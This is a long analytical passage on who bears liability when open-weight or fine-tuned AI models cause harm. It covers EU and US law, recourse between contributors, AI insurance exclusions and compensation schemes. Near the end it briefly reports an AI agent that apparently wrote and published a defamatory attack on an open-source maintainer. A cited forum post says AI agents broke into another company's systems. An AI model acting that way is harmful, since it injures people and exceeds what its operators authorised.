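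One reply is that society would lose useful work. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that proposed restrictions would chill the open development of advanced models, and notes that several states have tried to widen developers' liability for what others do with their models. The food laws give this concern some support, since Congress believed companies were holding back donations. But those laws also show that legislators can reassure donors without removing all responsibility. Limiting liability to gross negligence would work well for the adapter's author, because it would protect an honest amateur who missed a fault but not someone who knew that the adapter told stroke patients to wait and published it anyway.

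Developers can also object that they have no control after release. Nobel and colleagues argued that a developer that publishes its weights could not have met the continuing duties in California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The objection is strong against such duties but weaker against negligence claims, which can concern the care taken before release. A developer that cannot recall a model has more reason to test it first. If a fault emerges later, the developer can at least put a warning on the model's page.

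In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Hong Wu (2026) proposes exempting non-commercial, fully open AI systems from liability to encourage an open-source ecosystem. Wu accepts that openness may increase misuse, and would keep fault-based liability for everyone else. The exemption might cover fewer people than it first appears to, since neither the base model nor the adapter would qualify if "fully open" requires open training data. Where it did apply, perhaps to a well-documented hobby project, the injured person would bear the whole loss for the benefit of everyone who uses free software. That seems hard to justify unless a public fund compensates the victim.

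*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (David Atkinson, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view. Atkinson, a former lawyer for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, would hold open developers to the same standards as everyone else, apart from a safe harbour for research. To qualify, an organisation would have to be a non-profit devoted mainly to science, restrict its releases to non-commercial use, and give access only to verified researchers. A release that met these conditions would lose the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, because its licence would bar commercial use, so a research group working in both the US and the EU could not have both protections for the same release.

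### New US laws and proposals

The newsletter Hyperdimensional observes that attempts to pass general laws on the liability of software developers have mostly failed in the US, but that ordinary injury law applies to them anyway. Recent laws and proposals on AI would adjust that background in different ways:

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of open releases |
|---|---|---|
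| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No exception |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Senate bill from 2025 | No distinction between open and closed systems in its definitions |
| RISE Act (federal) | Senate bill from 2025 | Could protect open developers who publish enough documentation |
| CLAIM Act (federal) | House draft from October 2026 | Depends on who counts as a developer |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Outline from November 2026 | Not addressed in the sponsors' announcement |
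| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Template for states | Liability for five years after release |

**AB 316** stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including lack of causation, lack of foreseeability and the fault of others. The firm in version B therefore could not argue that the assistant ended the call on its own, but the base model company could still argue that the forum posts caused the error. Because the law covers people who modify a system, it applies to the adapter's author and to hobbyists as well as companies.

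The AI LEAD Act would settle the argument over whether software is a product by classifying every AI system as one. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal use. The son in version C would be a deployer under this bill, although the EU AI Act's definition excludes him.

The RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would limit developers' liability when professionals such as doctors use their AI. In exchange, according to VentureBeat, developers would have to disclose information about the system. A company that published both its weights and good documentation might benefit, but the developer of an adapter with no description would not. Like California's abandoned certification bill, the act would reduce the patient's legal options through a bargain the patient had no part in.

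Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify when developers are liable for harm that their agents cause, Nicholas Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It also aims to make it easier for injured people to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Its reach would depend largely on whether "developer" includes the integrator, who turns a model into an agent by connecting it to tools.

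**The SAFE AI Act** concerns the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That description fits an agent that breaks into another company's computers better than an assistant that ranks a call wrongly, and the triage assistant's base model is probably too small for the bill to cover. For a larger open model, the drafters would have to decide whether the original developer is still responsible for its actions after a stranger has fine-tuned it and given it new tools.

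The template bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make a frontier developer that releases weights strictly liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or modified version. The victim would not have to prove a defect. The bill would exempt integrators, deployers, end users and universities, which would place responsibility on the party that is often hard to reach under EU product law. One stroke is not a catastrophe in this sense, so the patient would have to use ordinary law.

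State and federal rules may also conflict. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would set a minimum and let states adopt stronger protections, so AB 316 could continue to apply. Alina Maria Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, that bill might again let defendants in California argue that the AI acted on its own.

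## Dividing the loss, and paying when a contributor cannot

In the EU, the stroke patient can demand the full €900,000 from any one of the liable parties. Whoever pays will want the others to contribute, a claim lawyers call recourse. How the parties share the loss affects the patient only if one of them cannot pay.

### Getting money back from other contributors

Under Article 14 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, an operator that has compensated the patient can claim against the other operators liable under the directive. National law determines their shares. Germany's product liability act of 1989, for example, divided the loss according to the circumstances, above all who had mainly caused the damage. The firm in version B would get its best evidence from replaying the stroke call at each stage of the model. If the base model already ranks the call as non-urgent, the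 company that released it will find it hard to deny a share.

Under Article 12(2), an integrator cannot recover from the maker of a defective software component if the integrator waived that right by contract and the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. A small enterprise in EU law has fewer than 50 staff and either an annual turnover or a balance sheet total of at most €10 million. An independent AI start-up with 45 staff and plenty of capital might therefore qualify if it has hardly any sales. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a five-person subsidiary of a large group would not qualify.

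The waiver binds only the integrator. The patient can still sue the small component maker, which would then have to recover the money from an integrator that may be bankrupt. A small supplier should therefore also ask the integrator for proof of insurance and a promise to cover claims that patients bring directly against the supplier.

It is unclear whether larger suppliers can obtain the same waiver. Article 15 bans only terms that limit a company's liability to the victim, which suggests that companies of any size may divide the loss between themselves. But the size limit in Article 12(2) would then have little purpose, so a court might conclude that larger suppliers cannot obtain the waiver.

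The AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but the agreement covers information and technical help, not money, so the parties have to add payment terms themselves. They can fix each party's percentage of a loss in advance, which avoids an argument over which part caused the error, and require the supplier to keep old versions of its component so the error can be replayed. The firm should look closely at any liability cap. If it pays the model company €20,000 a year for support and the contract caps the company's liability at one year's fees, the firm can recover at most €20,000, even if the company's share of the loss is €270,000.

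### Why a volunteer is out of reach

None of this helps the firm recover its loss from the adapter's author or the framework's volunteers. Article 14 does not apply to them, because the directive excludes non-commercial open-source software. The volunteers never agreed by contract to pay anything, and the licence on their files excludes their liability to the firm.

The directive leaves national rules on contribution in place, so the firm could still argue that a volunteer was negligent. The firm would have to find the volunteer, prove negligence, overcome the licence terms and then collect from someone who probably has little money. The licence would not protect a volunteer who meant to cause harm, at least in Germany, where nobody can exclude liability for intentional harm in advance.

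A small company that publishes a free adapter to attract customers, by contrast, may be liable under the directive. The liability exclusion in its open licence may not count as a waiver of recourse, because Article 12(2) requires a contractual agreement and a download may not create one. Licences also rarely mention recourse. The company would be safer with a short signed waiver from each business customer.

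### The €900,000 loss in version B

Suppose a court attributes 60% of the loss to the firm, 30% to the company that released the weights and 10% to the adapter's author. The firm can pay €500,000 in total, and nobody can find the author.

| Rule | Firm (share €540,000) | Releaser (share €270,000) | Author (share €90,000) | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each liable party owes the whole loss | €500,000 | €400,000 | €0 | €900,000 |
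| Each party owes only its own share | €500,000 | €270,000 | €0 | €770,000 |
| The releaser is exempt | €500,000 | €0 | €0 | €500,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the releaser pays €130,000 more than its share. It can claim €40,000 of that from the firm, which has no money left, and €90,000 from the missing author. The patient receives full compensation, and the releaser bears the risk that the others cannot pay.

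If the firm could pay the whole loss, it could then recover €270,000 from the releaser but not the author's €90,000. A court might split that €90,000 in the ratio of the remaining shares, so that the firm bore €600,000 and the releaser €300,000. Or it might leave the whole €90,000 with the firm, which chose the adapter.

The releaser's strongest objection is that its payment does not depend on its share. It would owe the patient €400,000 even if the court had put its share at 1%. A vendor can check a customer's finances before signing a contract, but a company that publishes weights cannot choose who downloads them, so it has to cover the debts of strangers. But the releaser is liable only if its own weights were defective and contributed to the harm, and the patient had even less opportunity to check the firm's finances. Someone has to bear the missing €130,000, and the releaser can insure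 against that loss more easily than the patient can.

Many US states limit joint liability. Florida abolished it for most negligence claims in 2006, so Tesla owed only its one-third share of the compensation in the Autopilot case. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as the cost of care but limits each defendant to its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

When each party owes only its own share of the loss, defendants can gain by blaming someone who is not in court, such as a contributor nobody can trace. If the firm persuaded a jury to raise the anonymous author's share to 30% and lower its own to 40%, the patient would receive €630,000 instead of €770,000.

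If the releaser is exempt, the patient loses €400,000. Compensation therefore depends heavily on whether free weights that attract paying customers count as a commercial release, which is disputed. Even a liable releaser may be outside the EU and refuse to pay.

### How insurers have treated AI

If the firm had at least €900,000 of liability insurance, the patient would be paid in full wherever the firm owes the whole loss, even if the releaser is exempt. Where each party owes only its own share, the firm's insurer and the releaser would together pay €810,000, leaving the author's €90,000 unpaid. Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI errors because they did not mention AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", and US insurers are ending it (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

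Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard wording for many US commercial policies. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, which took effect in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI from the cover for products and completed work, which a firm selling a triage assistant would need.

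The definition in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any machine-based learning system trained on data and able to create content or responses. The triage assistant clearly fits. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* adds that the definitions do not distinguish a company's own AI tools from those of third parties, so building on someone else's weights would not help the firm avoid the exclusion.

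The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including professional liability. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that it applies to the use or development of AI and even to a customer's failure to notice that a third party's content came from AI. A software firm with both this exclusion and CG 40 47 in its policies would probably have no cover for the stroke.

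Regulators have mostly let insurers use such wording. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report that US states approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Speakers quoted in Independent Agent put the approval rate at over 41% and outright refusals at under 1%. The two approval rates probably cover different sets of filings, but refusals seem to be rare.

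It is harder to find out how many customers have lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Some insurers may prefer to charge more for the risk than to exclude it.

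Other insurers have started to offer cover that names AI. CFC added it to an intellectual property policy in September (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). That could help the firm if a music publisher sued over the weights, but not if a patient sued. In November Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents (Rosanes 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The firm in version B should check that any such policy covers bodily injury and components made by unknown authors.

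### Why the risk is hard to insure

Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which can let a whole run of defective goods through before anyone notices. One error then leads to thousands of claims, and insurers have little past data to price the risk. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* also describes pricing as unsettled, even though courts tend to hold the people or companies behind an agent responsible.

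A rough calculation for the triage assistant shows why shared weights are a problem. In the earlier example, 400 clinics share a base model that makes the same dangerous mistake 80 times a year in 8 million calls. If eight of those 80 calls end as badly as the stroke patient's, the yearly loss is

8 × €900,000 = €7.2 million,

or €18,000 per clinic and 90 cents per call. Clinics could probably afford that.

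If the eight cases expected each year were independent, the actual number would be between 3 and 14 in about 97% of years, and an insurer could set aside enough money. But if the model company releases an update that makes the mistake ten times as common, and all the clinics install it, the year's loss rises to about €72 million, when premiums were meant to cover €7.2 million. Signing up more clinics that use the same model would not reduce this risk. An insurer would need customers with different models, a limit on its total payments, or reinsurance from a larger company.

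### Compulsory insurance

EU law requires vehicle owners to have liability insurance, and each member state must have a body that compensates the victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles. A similar arrangement for AI would compensate victims when the firm is insolvent or the author cannot be found. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed one half of this arrangement, compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, along with strict liability of up to €2 million for death or injury. That amount would have been enough for the stroke patient, but the Commission did not include compulsory insurance in the AI Liability Directive it proposed two years later.

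If the triage assistant is a medical device, EU law already requires its manufacturer to have sufficient financial cover for its potential product liability, in proportion to the device's risk, its type and the size of the company. A firm of 20 people could therefore argue that it may carry less cover than a large one, although a missed stroke harms the patient just as much.

The terms of the policy matter too. French law required Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the maker of the defective breast implants, to have liability insurance, but its policy covered only damage in France. In 2020 the Court of Justice refused to use the EU ban on discrimination by nationality to extend the policy to a patient in Germany. A firm that sells the assistant in several countries would need cover in all of them.

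Compulsory insurance suits integrators because the law already requires providers of high-risk systems to identify themselves and register. It suits volunteers badly because most hobbyists would stop or publish anonymously if everyone who uploaded an adapter needed a policy. Police and insurers can trace a car by its number plate, but a downloaded model carries nothing that identifies who is running it.

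Another option is to place the duty on whoever runs the model. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, proposes that anyone who deploys a model should answer for its actions as if they had acted themselves. This would include a private person who runs an open model at home, so nobody could avoid liability by using open-source AI. One commenter objected that people could set up a limited company just to hold the risk, and others suggested compulsory insurance. Strict liability would need such insurance, because a victim can recover little from a company with no assets. In version C, however, this rule would make the son compensate his own mother for bad advice from software he had no practical way of testing.

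### Industry funds and national schemes

An industry fund collects money from companies in advance and pays victims when no liable party can. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds work this way for tanker spills. They pay when the shipowner is exempt, cannot pay or owes less than the damage. Their money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. The US vaccine injury programme relies on a tax on each vaccine dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents.

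Oil deliveries and vaccine doses are easy to count and tax, while an open-weight model can change hands without payment or any record. A levy on downloads would make free models cost money and would miss copies that people pass to one another. A levy on providers of high-risk systems would be more practical, since a regulator knows who they are. In the example above, 90 cents per call would cover the expected losses. The fund could charge less to providers that tested their systems well, so that careful providers did not subsidise careless ones. It could also pay the mother in version C, but the clinics would then be paying for harm from a hobby project they had nothing to do with.

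Article 8(5) of the Product Liability Directive, which allows national compensation schemes, also covers cases where the liable parties are insolvent or no longer exist. It leaves unclear whether a patient who has received €500,000 of a €900,000 loss has failed "to obtain compensation". A state that sets up a scheme should specify that it also covers people who have been paid only part of their loss, since a small firm will often be able to pay something.

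Version C raises another doubt because the directive does not apply to non-commercial open-source software. A state can still pay for such injuries under its own rules, since Recital 11 leaves health systems, social security and insurance schemes outside the directive. The Nordic countries already compensate many patients injured in health care without requiring proof of negligence. Such a scheme could help a patient who called a clinic, but probably not the mother who asked her son's computer.

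National schemes are the easiest option to apply to open models because they need neither a defendant nor a contract. But taxpayers or other companies pay, so the people who caused the harm have no financial reason to be more careful. A scheme could reduce this problem by taking over the patient's claim and pursuing anyone it can find.

### When nobody can identify the maker

US courts have developed two rules for victims who cannot prove which of several defendants caused their injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns toward a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove who had fired it. California's highest court held both hunters liable unless one of them could show that the shot was not his.

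In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff alleged that DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage, had caused her tumours. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she could not find out which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. Not all states accepted this rule. In a 1992 DES case, the Dutch supreme court went further and allowed claimants to demand full compensation from any one of the makers.

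*Summers* could help if two known people had each carelessly fine-tuned the assistant and nobody had recorded which version was used for the call. It does not fit the case of the missing adapter author, where the difficulty is finding one contributor rather than choosing between several careless people already in court. Replaying the call could often identify the faulty step anyway.

The market-share rule from *Sindell* fits open models even less well. The DES pills were interchangeable, so a company's market share was a fair estimate of the harm it had caused, but two open-weight models can give different answers to the same stroke call. There is also no reliable measure of market share, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a thousand clinics. Even if there were, an anonymous author cannot be made to pay a percentage. The rule might work for many identical copies of one defective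 file, but those copies would come from the same original author.

In February 2026, an AI agent run by an unidentified operator published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the operator came forward, but only anonymously. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be AI. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology and reports that the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

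Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub, which hosted its account, to keep the account as a public record. The account later became inactive. Shambaugh had found clues about the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. In the US, someone in this position can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a platform to disclose the account holder's details. The firm in version B could do the same to find the adapter's author, but might spend more than the author could pay.

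An EU product liability claim would not cover an attack on someone's reputation. Ramakrishnan proposes that US courts allow negligence claims for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Even under that rule, Shambaugh would have to show which model wrote the post, because the operator had switched between models from several providers. *Summers* would help him only if he could sue all the providers and show that each had been careless.
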